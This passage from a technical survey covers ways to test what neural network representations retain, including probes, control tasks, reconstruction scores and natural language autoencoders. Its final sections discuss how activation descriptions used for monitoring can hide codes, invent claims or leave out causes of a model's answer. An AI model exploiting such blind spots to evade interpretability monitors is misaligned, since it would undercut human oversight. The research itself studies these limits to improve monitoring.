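Control tasks can also change the conclusion about a layer. From ELMo's first contextual layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Accuracy alone would suggest a small loss of grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so the probe can't use it as a shortcut as easily.

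The same effect makes selectivity a poor score for comparing bottlenecks of different widths. A linear probe on eight numbers cannot memorise random tags for thousands of words, so its control accuracy will be low whatever the bottleneck has kept. If a bottleneck lowered accuracy to 85% on the real tags and 20% on the random tags, selectivity would be 65, higher than for any probe in the table, even though the bottleneck had lost a good deal of information. Selectivity is more useful for checking whether memorising could explain a particular probe's score.

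Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. A control task only works if there is something for the probe to memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict success or failure from states at different points in a model's written reasoning, and the obvious shortcut is to use the state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes did better than the second control.

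Many papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels of individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification, and accuracy on new examples fell to 33.2%, about chance. Labels shuffled this way contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so accuracy had to fall to about chance unless the experiment had a fault, such as test examples leaking into the training set. This control catches such faults, but it does not measure how well the probe could do by memorising a shortcut.

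A probe's accuracy on its training examples is very weak evidence that it will work on new ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 nonlinear probes to predict a model's answer from its activations. On the training data, 591 of them ranked the right answer in their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time. On new examples, 165 of those 591 did so at least half the time, and the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time.

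A low score can also result from the probe's limitations. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed a vision-language model for its answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. Selectivity was above 25 points at the state from which the model produces its answer, but below 10 at an internal vector that the model feeds back to itself as a kind of visual thought. The paper takes this as a sign that the fed-back vector contains nothing specific to the answer, but a linear probe trained on so few questions could easily miss information that is there.

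### Counting the bits a probe needs

Probes trained on two different representations can reach the same final accuracy even though one needs far more training examples to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. In their setup, Alice has a set of representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The better the representations predict the labels, the fewer bits she needs, but Bob also needs the probe that makes the predictions.

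Their online code avoids sending the probe's weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then each train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on the labels that Bob now has. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block of labels, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until she has sent them all. If pᵢ is the probe trained after block i, the total is

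L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here is a small invented case with 800 reviews, two possible labels, and two representations, A and B.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.22 | 44 | 0.60 | 120 |
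| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Total | | | 254 | | 390 |

After 400 examples, the two probes predict equally well, so an ordinary comparison would show no difference between the representations. The description length is 136 bits longer for B because the probe on B learned more slowly. If a probe trained on all 800 labels would also need 0.20 bits per label, encoding the labels alone would take 160 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining bits, 94 for A and 230 for B, as the number needed to describe the probe itself.

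They tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's context-free embeddings, this probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The description length still distinguished the two tasks, at 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. A second version of the method, which counts the probe's weights directly in the description length and prunes unnecessary ones, gave similar results. At the first contextual layer, it cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but left 272 and 260 for the random ones.

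Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. It always ranked ELMo's two contextual layers in the same order, while their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers still have to choose a family of probes, and that usable information, by contrast, does not reflect how many examples the probe needs. The right measure for a bottleneck depends on how many labelled examples people will have when they use it. Someone with a few hundred examples of a rare kind of misuse will get a much better monitor from A than from B. A narrow bottleneck may even shorten the description, because a probe with fewer inputs has fewer weights to learn. This could partly make up for the information the bottleneck discards.

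### What the full representation adds

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to measure what a layer adds to a word embedding. The same method can test a bottleneck if the baseline B is the bottleneck's output instead of the word embedding, and Z is the full representation before the bottleneck. One probe receives B and Z side by side, and a second receives B with zeros in place of Z, so that both have the same number of inputs. The difference in their performance is the gain, which measures the usable information that Z adds to B.

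Subtracting one probe's score from the other can mislead when the bottleneck does useful computation. Suppose the full representation is the scrambled code from the three-bit example, and the bottleneck compares its two entries and outputs only the sentiment. A linear probe gets 0 bits about sentiment from the full representation and 1 bit from the bottleneck, so subtraction makes the full representation look one bit worse. The gain, however, is 0 bits, which is correct because the bottleneck left out nothing about sentiment that the probe could have used.

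If the bottleneck is a linear projection and the probes are linear, the gain in the conditional version equals the plain drop in usable information, because any weighted sum of B and Z is also a weighted sum of Z alone. The packed code is an example, since 4a + 2b + c is a linear projection of the three bits a, b and c. A linear probe gets 1 bit about sentiment from the three bits and 0.15 from the packed number, so the gain is 0.85 bits even though the packed number determines all three bits. A positive gain can mean that the bottleneck lost the information or that it kept it in a form the chosen probe cannot decode. With a flexible enough probe, the gain for the packed code falls to zero.

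Overfitting can also distort the gain. With few training examples, a probe that receives 4,096 extra inputs may fit noise in them and do worse than a probe trained without them, even though it could in principle ignore them. A negative gain is a sign of this overfitting.

*State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a good score that came entirely from a baseline. The study tested models that predict brain activity in people watching films. Models that received only the film, and no brain recordings, reached a correlation of 0.320 with the measured activity. The best model with access to earlier recordings did only slightly better, at 0.349. A second test had models predict how one person's responses differed between two viewings of the same film, which cancelled out the film's own contribution. The film-only models scored 0% on this test by construction, and the model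 with access to earlier recordings scored 5.5%.

### Fewer inputs, weaker probes

A probe's capacity depends on how many numbers it receives. The probes in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) receive 4,096 numbers. For a yes-or-no variable, the linear probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters, and the nonlinear probe, with 256 hidden units, has 1,049,089. On a bottleneck of 8 numbers, the same designs would have 9 and 2,561 parameters.

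A linear probe with d inputs can fit every possible yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 examples, as long as the examples don't all lie on one hyperplane. This means a full-width probe, with 4,096 inputs, can fit even random labels on 4,097 examples, while a probe with 8 inputs is guaranteed to fit them on only 9.

The simplest remedy is to use a more flexible probe on the bottleneck. With 410 hidden units, a nonlinear probe on 8 inputs has 4,101 parameters, almost the same number as the linear probe on the full representation. Two probes with the same number of parameters can still differ in capability, but if accuracy at the bottleneck stays low as the probe grows, the probe is less likely to be the cause. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a check on small models trained on formal puzzles. In one case, a linear probe scored 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the low score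 was not due to the linear probe's simplicity.

Narrowing the input can also raise a probe's score. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) trained linear projections so that the distance between two projected sentence vectors would match people's ratings of how far apart the sentences are in meaning. They ran a rank sweep, training a new projection for each number of dimensions. At layer 18 of RoBERTa large, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.29 for two dimensions to 0.77 for 64, then fell to 0.54 for all 1,024. A projection to 1,024 dimensions can reproduce any projection to 64 by setting the other 960 to zero, so the lower score must come from training the projection on a small dataset, not from 64 dimensions containing more meaning than 1,024.

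Claims that a property occupies very few dimensions also need some care, because a linear probe choosing among K classes uses at most K − 1 directions of its input. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) includes a proof. The probe's choice depends only on differences between class scores, and K − 1 of these differences determine the rest. There is therefore always a subspace of K − 1 dimensions (a single line for two-class sentiment) that preserves all the probe's predictions.

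*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that single directions retain nearly all the performance of a full linear probe at telling reasoning from memorisation. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a linear probe needs only one direction to separate two classes. Hewitt and Liang's probe limited to 10 directions is more informative. A linear probe for their 45 tags can use up to 44 directions, and cutting it to 10 reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points.

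The results of a rank sweep also depend on whether the researcher trains a new probe at each step. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions that distinguish languages from several models' representations and tested whether a probe could still identify the language. In one model, a probe trained before the removal scored 92.5% with ten directions removed and 99.5% with a hundred removed. Removing more directions can't add information, so these scores don't measure how much information remained. They depended on how the removal disturbed the directions the probe used. Probes retrained after each removal never fell below 99.7%. For a bottleneck, a probe trained on the full representation shows whether an existing decoder would keep working, while a retrained probe shows what a new decoder could recover.

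### Which directions to keep

Two bottlenecks of the same width can give very different probe scores, depending on how their directions were chosen. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) study trained lenses, which are decoders that predict the token a language model will eventually rank highest. A trained lens takes an activation from the middle of the model, corrects it with a learned matrix, and passes it through the model's own output layer. In GPT-2 Small, they compared several ways of limiting this correction to 64 directions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's own.

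| How they obtained the 64 directions | Divergence at the final layer, relative to the full correction |
|---|---|
| Trained with 64 directions from the start | within 7% |
| Trained in full, then cut to its 64 strongest directions | 54% higher |
| Trained in full, then projected onto a random 64-dimensional subspace | more than ten times as high |

The 64 strongest directions held only 59% of the full correction's squared size, so the full correction was not approximately low-rank. Training with a 64-direction limit found a different matrix that predicts almost as well as the full correction. This is possible because the two matrices need to agree only on activations the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output layer. A researcher who had tried only the truncated version would have concluded that 64 directions were too few.

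This design limits only the correction, and the activation still passes through at full width. The experiment therefore shows how much the choice of directions matters for a decoder, but not that 64 numbers can replace the whole activation.

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) narrowed the representation itself. They predicted people's brain responses to spoken language from language models' representations. Their supervised method, reduced-rank regression, has three steps.

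1. Fit a linear map from the representations to the recorded responses.
2. Find the k main patterns in that map's predictions, and the k directions in the representation that produce them.
3. Keep only those directions, fit a new linear map from them to the responses, and test it on held-out recordings.

They repeated this for many values of k and did the same with the first k principal components. They considered performance to have levelled off when each of five percentiles of the scores across recording sites, from the 10th to the 90th, reached 99% of its maximum. For nine people listening to a podcast, the supervised directions met this criterion with 20 dimensions on average, while principal components generally needed hundreds. The supervised version often did better than the full representation, probably because it left out directions that contributed mostly noise.

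The supervised method uses the brain recordings to pick its directions, so it could have picked ones that suited a particular set of people. Paris and Finn tested this by leaving out one person at a time. Directions learned from the other listeners worked about as well for the person left out, though the gap was larger in one of the three datasets. Directions learned on one dataset transferred less efficiently to another, but still did better than principal components.

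A probe that fails on the first 20 principal components may still succeed on 20 other directions. But sometimes the leading components do contain the variable of interest. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that keeping only the first 64 components barely changed the score of a simple probe for rhetorical questions and made other linear probes more stable to train.

A random projection of the same size is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on variance or labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) projects activations onto 64 random directions and rightly warns against treating the result as a chance baseline. The projected vectors still come from the network and may contain plenty of information about the variable.

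Suppose two classes differ along one direction of a 4,096-dimensional representation, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. A random 64-dimensional subspace keeps on average 1/64 of the squared distance between the class averages, so the distance shrinks by a factor of about 8 while the noise along each direction stays the same. Classes that were 16 standard deviations apart end up 2 apart, and the best possible accuracy falls from almost 100% to 84%. If a probe is only as accurate on the bottleneck as on a random projection of the same size, there is no evidence that the bottleneck selects for the variable. A random projection loses much less when the representations occupy only a few directions, so it is then harder to beat.

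Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, use random directions to separate changes in a representation from changes in the probe. They draw 256 directions once, hold them fixed throughout a network's training, and measure how well the projections track each example's difficulty, defined as the finished network's error on it. The relationship grew stronger in two image-regression tasks and stayed about the same in image classification. The effects were small. In the regression task of estimating surface orientation, the share of variance that a single projection could explain rose from about 3% to 6%.

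### A pendulum with two true dimensions

For most data, nobody knows how many dimensions a sufficient bottleneck needs. A frictionless pendulum is an exception, because its angle and angular velocity determine its state. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, trained networks on 1,000 one-second simulated videos of a pendulum and tested them on 200 more. Each frame had 784 pixels. An encoder compressed two successive frames into k numbers and was trained to make the code for one moment predict the code for the next. Training did not use the angle or the velocity, and it did not require the encoder to reconstruct the frames.

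The estimated information between successive codes rose until the code had two dimensions (k = 2), then levelled off. Probes could not accurately recover the pendulum's angle or angular velocity from a one-dimensional code, but they recovered both from a two-dimensional one. In that code, the angle corresponded to position around a ring and the angular velocity to distance from its centre.

No weighted sum of the two coordinates gives the distance from the centre, so a strictly linear probe would have failed on velocity for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck. The probe that Martini and colleagues call linear first expands the code into 512 fixed, random nonlinear features and trains only a linear readout on top. They compared it with ordinary nonlinear probes (MLPs) over ten training runs of the encoder at each width. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the recovered angle.

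| Probe | Width 2, best run | Width 2, mean | Width 8, best run | Width 8, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of 512 random features | 1.62° | 15.79° | 0.17° | 0.20° |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 128 units | 0.28° | 13.49° | 0.20° | 0.23° |
| MLP, three hidden layers of 1,024 units | 0.23° | 13.44° | 0.17° | 0.21° |

In the best run at width 2, the simple probe's error was almost six times that of the smaller MLP. The code contained the information about the angle, but in a curved layout that the simple probe could only approximate. At width 8 the gap disappeared, although the nearest-neighbour estimators indicated that the code still lay on a two-dimensional surface. The six extra numbers let the encoder arrange the same information in a form that the simple probe could use, but added no measurable information about the pendulum.

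The averages for width 2 have a different cause. They are dominated by runs with errors of tens of degrees, and replacing the small MLP with one with over two million parameters did not help. In those runs, the encoder had probably failed to learn a good code. Wider codes trained much more reliably. The narrowest bottleneck that can hold the information may therefore be a poor choice in practice, because training often fails to find a good code and, even when it succeeds, a simple decoder cannot make full use of that code.

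This was an easy setting, with clean simulated images of a single pendulum. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) used a related method and also estimated about two dimensions for a single pendulum, and about four for a double pendulum, whose state has four variables. For text, the correct number of dimensions isn't known, so estimates can't be checked this way.

### A worked protocol

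These controls are most useful in combination. In an example with invented numbers, a network processes film reviews and passes its 4,096-dimensional representation through a bottleneck of 8 dimensions. Half the reviews are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researcher trains every probe from scratch on 20,000 reviews and tests it on 5,000 others.

In the control task, all reviews of a film get the same random verdict, and every film in the test set also appears in the training set. To solve this task, a probe has to identify the film and memorise its verdict, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to identify words. The untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, and the researcher probes it at full width.

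| Input to the probe | Dimensions | Sentiment, linear | Sentiment, nonlinear | Control, linear | Control, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 4,096 | 92% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 80% | 91% | 51% | 54% |
| Random projection | 8 | 60% | 61% | 51% | 51% |
| Untrained network | 4,096 | 75% | 76% | 70% | 87% |

The linear probe loses 12 points of accuracy at the bottleneck, and the nonlinear probe loses 2. Most of the linear probe's drop therefore comes from a change in how the information is encoded, and a larger decoder can recover that information. A linear monitor attached at the bottleneck would still be less accurate.

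With the nonlinear probe, the bottleneck scores 30 points higher than the random projection, so its eight numbers are far better for predicting sentiment than eight arbitrary ones. The researcher should average over several random projections, since a single one may score unusually high or low. The untrained network's 76% shows how well a probe can predict sentiment from the review's words when the network has had no training. Such baselines are often high. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tags, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer.

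At the bottleneck, the nonlinear probe is barely better than guessing on the control task, so memorising films cannot explain its 91% accuracy. Memorisation may explain part of the 93% at full width, where the probe can identify films well. If some films get mostly good reviews, knowing the film helps predict whether a review is positive. The 2 points lost at the bottleneck might then reflect information about films rather than sentiment in the text. Testing the probes on films that never appear in the training set would show whether this is the case.

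Other results would have supported other conclusions.

| Invented result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Both probes score about 80% at the bottleneck, and larger probes and more data don't help | The bottleneck lost information about sentiment, or encodes it in a way that none of these probes can read |
| The bottleneck scores 80% and the random projection 79% | The bottleneck does not favour sentiment, and any eight directions would do about as well |
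| The bottleneck scores 91% and the untrained network 90% | The text itself makes sentiment easy to predict, so the score says little about what the network learned |
| The nonlinear probe scores 91% on sentiment and 89% on the control | The probe may be memorising films |
| The bottleneck scores 94% and the full representation 92% | The bottleneck made the information easier to use, or the full-width probe overfitted. It cannot have added information |

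None of these results shows whether the network uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover it from the trained model. Testing whether the network uses a property takes an intervention such as amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the property and see whether the output changes.

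Detecting small differences in accuracy also requires enough test data. With 5,000 reviews, the gap between 93% and 91% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 reviews, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the gap could easily be noise.

A small average loss can be a large loss for one kind of meaning. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 test reviews are sarcastic. The probe on the full representation gets 190 of them right and the probe on the bottleneck gets 90, while the two do equally well on everything else. The difference of 100 reviews is 2% of the test set, which accounts for the entire drop from 93% to 91%. The bottleneck would look nearly lossless for sentiment, even though its probe does slightly worse than guessing on sarcastic reviews. To notice this, the researcher has to think of sarcasm beforehand and score those reviews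 separately.

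## Reconstruction as a test of what was kept

A probe can only test for a variable that someone has thought of, such as sarcasm in film reviews. Reconstruction avoids the need to choose variables in advance. The researcher trains a decoder to rebuild the original representation from the bottleneck's output, then measures the error. If the error is zero, the bottleneck has kept everything that was in the representation. In practice the error is almost never zero, and it is hard to work out what the missing part contained.

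### Explained variance and cosine similarity

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. If h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one, h̄ the average of the originals, and E an average over examples, then

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that ignores the bottleneck and always outputs the average scores 0. R² usually means the same quantity. Definitions vary slightly, and the version in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error, so a decoder that is off by the same vector every time still scores 1.

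Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and ĥ, averaged over examples. It ignores length, and it can be high even when the decoder gives the same output for every example. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, and the individual parts average to zero. A decoder that always outputs the shared vector has a cosine similarity of 0.995 and an FVE of 0.

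Both scores weight a direction by its size, regardless of what it encodes. For example, a representation might have two directions, where the value along the first is +9.95 or −9.95 depending on a review's topic and the value along the second is +1 or −1 depending on its sentiment. If topic and sentiment are independent and evenly split, the first direction has a variance of 99 and the second a variance of 1.

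| Direction the bottleneck keeps | FVE | Cosine similarity | Accuracy on topic | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.995 | 100% | 50% |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.10 | 50% | 100% |

For sentiment, the bottleneck that allows 99% of the variance to be rebuilt is useless, and the one that allows 1% is perfect.

A high score does rule out the complete loss of any high-variance direction. If a decoder can do no better than guess the average along some direction, the FVE falls short of 1 by at least that direction's share of the variance. An FVE above 0.99 therefore means that the bottleneck kept something about every direction with a share of 1% or more, but it may have lost smaller ones entirely. With 4,096 directions of equal variance, a bottleneck could discard 40 of them and still score above 0.99.

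A low reconstruction score is harder to interpret, because an efficient bottleneck should also score low. The three-bit example shows this when the decoder has to reconstruct topic, sentiment and length.

| Code | Bits about the input | FVE, linear decoder | FVE, best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Packed | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Scrambled | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The label-only code is the most efficient for sentiment, but it has the lowest FVE with the best decoder because it correctly discards topic and length. With a linear decoder, all three codes tie. A low FVE alone doesn't show whether the bottleneck dropped irrelevant detail or meaning, or whether the decoder was too weak.

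### How much of its input a layer keeps

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well each layer's input can be reconstructed from its output in nine image classifiers. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small patch of its input, so they worked with single patches, which keeps the decoder small even in wide networks. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, fitted a linear decoder from the layer's output back to the patch, and computed R² on 8,000 other images.

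In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. One of the seven is ResNet-50, where Alain and Bengio's probes classified photographs better at deeper layers. A layer can evidently discard most of the variance in its input while the network makes the class easier to decode. The discarded part may remain elsewhere in ResNet-50, because skip connections carry each block's input around its layers.

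Some of this loss would occur with any weights, so Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the measurement with random filters of the same shape. In 10 of 13 networks (the original nine and four trained on smaller datasets), the trained filters kept slightly less on average than the random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18. Without this baseline, we would attribute a reconstruction score to training when it mostly depends on the layer's shape and its data.

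A measure that Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression was a better guide to R². It is the number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. Four layers of ResNet-50, each mapping 1,152 inputs to 128 outputs, show why width alone is a poor guide.

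| Layer | R² | Effective compression |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 6.9 |
| Second | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Third | 0.52 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 0.38 | 7.6 |

The second layer scores well because its input varies along about half as many directions, so there is less to lose. The last layer of VGG16 showed a similar effect, with an R² of 0.98 after training on ten classes and 0.75 after training on a hundred. Random filters showed the same gap, so it comes from the layer's input. Partial neural collapse would produce this result, since ten tight clusters vary along far fewer directions than a hundred do. A layer's input can therefore be reconstructed almost perfectly because earlier layers have already discarded most of the detail.

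R² can also rank two layers differently than mutual information does. Spiridonov and colleagues compared the two measures in simplified models with added noise, where they could compute both exactly. In two layers of a ResNet18, the trained filters carried less information about the input than random filters but had a higher R² when the noise was low. Mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise, however small its variance, while R² depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. In another test, on tiny black-and-white patches, they compared task-trained encoders with random ones. The encoder that retained more information had the higher R² in only 68% of pairs with a linear decoder, compared with 90% with the best possible decoder.

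### Splicing the rebuilt activation back in

Instead of measuring distance, a researcher can put the rebuilt activation into the running network in place of the original and see how much worse the network's predictions become. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the formula for a language model:

loss recovered = (L_rebuilt − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero)

L_original is the model's normal next-token prediction error, L_rebuilt is the error with the rebuilt activation, and L_zero is the error when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means the rebuilt activation is no better than zeros. In the two-direction example, suppose the later layers use only sentiment. Keeping only the first direction then recovers none of the loss, and keeping only the second recovers all of it, so this score ranks the two directions in the opposite order from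 FVE.

Loss recovered is a standard score for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of directions, ideally only a few, from a large learned dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of 0.94 to 0.98 on Pythia-160M, a small language model. In one setting, ten times as much training data raised the score only from 0.972 to 0.977.

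These numbers are weak evidence about narrow bottlenecks. The autoencoders used between about 1,100 and 2,000 dictionary directions per token on average, while Pythia-160M's activations have only 768 entries, so the "sparse" code contained more non-zero numbers than the vector it replaced. Results from such a small model also don't show what happens in large ones.

Even a score of 0.95 can mean the model has become much worse, because the score is measured against the enormous damage done by zeroing the activation. If a model's normal loss is 3 and zeroing raises it to 10, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a loss of 3.35. That increase of 0.35 is slightly more than the gap between the constant-width models with 200 million and 500 million parameters in the variable-width experiments. By that comparison, the splice harms the model as much as removing over half of its parameters.

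The score is also an average over ordinary text. If a distinction affects one token in ten thousand, a code can lose it without a visible change in the loss. Computing the loss only on text where the distinction matters would address this, but someone would again have to name the distinction first.

### Text as the bottleneck

In the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, the bottleneck is a written description of fewer than 500 tokens. The model that writes it is the activation verbaliser (AV), and the one that rebuilds the vector is the activation reconstructor (AR). For an activation h and its description z, training minimises

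E‖h − AR(z)‖², with z written by AV from h

Every activation is first scaled to length 1, so its original length doesn't affect the score. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser outputs discrete words, and the error can't be backpropagated through them, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation. Two other choices make it readable. Before the main training, both models learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty later keeps the verbaliser close to that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. With the summaries, the FVE typically starts at 0.3 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

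The readable descriptions could still contain a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE dropped only a little, so it depends mostly on what the descriptions mean in ordinary language.

A verbaliser could also take a shortcut by quoting the prompt, since the work on exact prompt inversion found that an activation almost always determines its prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation, but they trained on contexts too long to fit in the description, so the verbaliser could not copy everything.

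Models fine-tuned to hint at a word without ever saying it offer a better test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* applied existing verbalisers to such models, and the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of positions, although it never appeared in the text. The verbalisers might have inferred the word from the hints, but the result suggests that a verbaliser can still work after its target model has changed slightly. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

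### Do descriptions improve with the score?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote five tests of whether a grader could recover known facts from the descriptions. For three Claude models, results improved as FVE rose during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are more useful for comparing NLAs with one another than for showing what an NLA adds.

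Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where the descriptions do add usable information. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text itself. Qwen3-8B computed those activations from the same text, so the gain is only in how usable the information is.

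However, better reconstruction didn't always bring better descriptions. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at indicating a book's period or the method behind a quick answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts which help reconstruction more displace facts which help it only slightly. If so, the two-direction problem also occurs in written descriptions, which lose a detail that matters to an auditor because it accounts for little variance.

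The descriptions can also become less truthful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and had a language model judge the results. An index combining the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects rose with the FVE (correlation 0.78 to 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a high but roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on the counting method.

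For four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the judge rated 76 to 93% of the claims in their descriptions as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Using the same descriptions, the judge picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. One source passage said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that his real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that someone's real name was coming, which was enough to recognise the passage, but it gave several invented names instead of the real one.

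### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this from the objective, because a description only has to distinguish an activation from the others for it to be rebuilt. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, so the reconstructor may not need the second, which explains what the activation does. Replacing the second part with a false explanation would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector.

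Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the truth of a description's claims affects the reconstruction score. Removing a single true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the topic also increased the error more than removing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score depends on how close a claim is to the text, and that true claims help more because they tend to be closest. All the removed claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing or intending.

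Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns the objection into a short proof. Let σ be a rule that consistently swaps words, for instance "positive" and "negative". Apply σ to everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it rebuilds the vector:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the new descriptions would get every sentiment backwards. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a reader will understand a description correctly. The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs behave this way, and the paraphrase and translation tests are evidence that they mostly don't. But Denamganaï cites a related experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA from implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only a tenth as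 many of its claims were plausible.

Denamganaï then measured what readers can learn from descriptions of real conversations. A language model saw the description of an activation and several short accounts, and had to choose the true one. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the result with a description from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect result. When the false accounts came from other conversations, readers scored 58 to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B, whether they used the descriptions or the activations through the reconstructor. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two details changed, the language model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript instead of the description, it scored 92 to 100%.

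So a high FVE shows that a description narrows down which activation it came from, and usually that it has the right general subject. It is weak evidence that any particular statement in the description is true. If the description omits something, that is also weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

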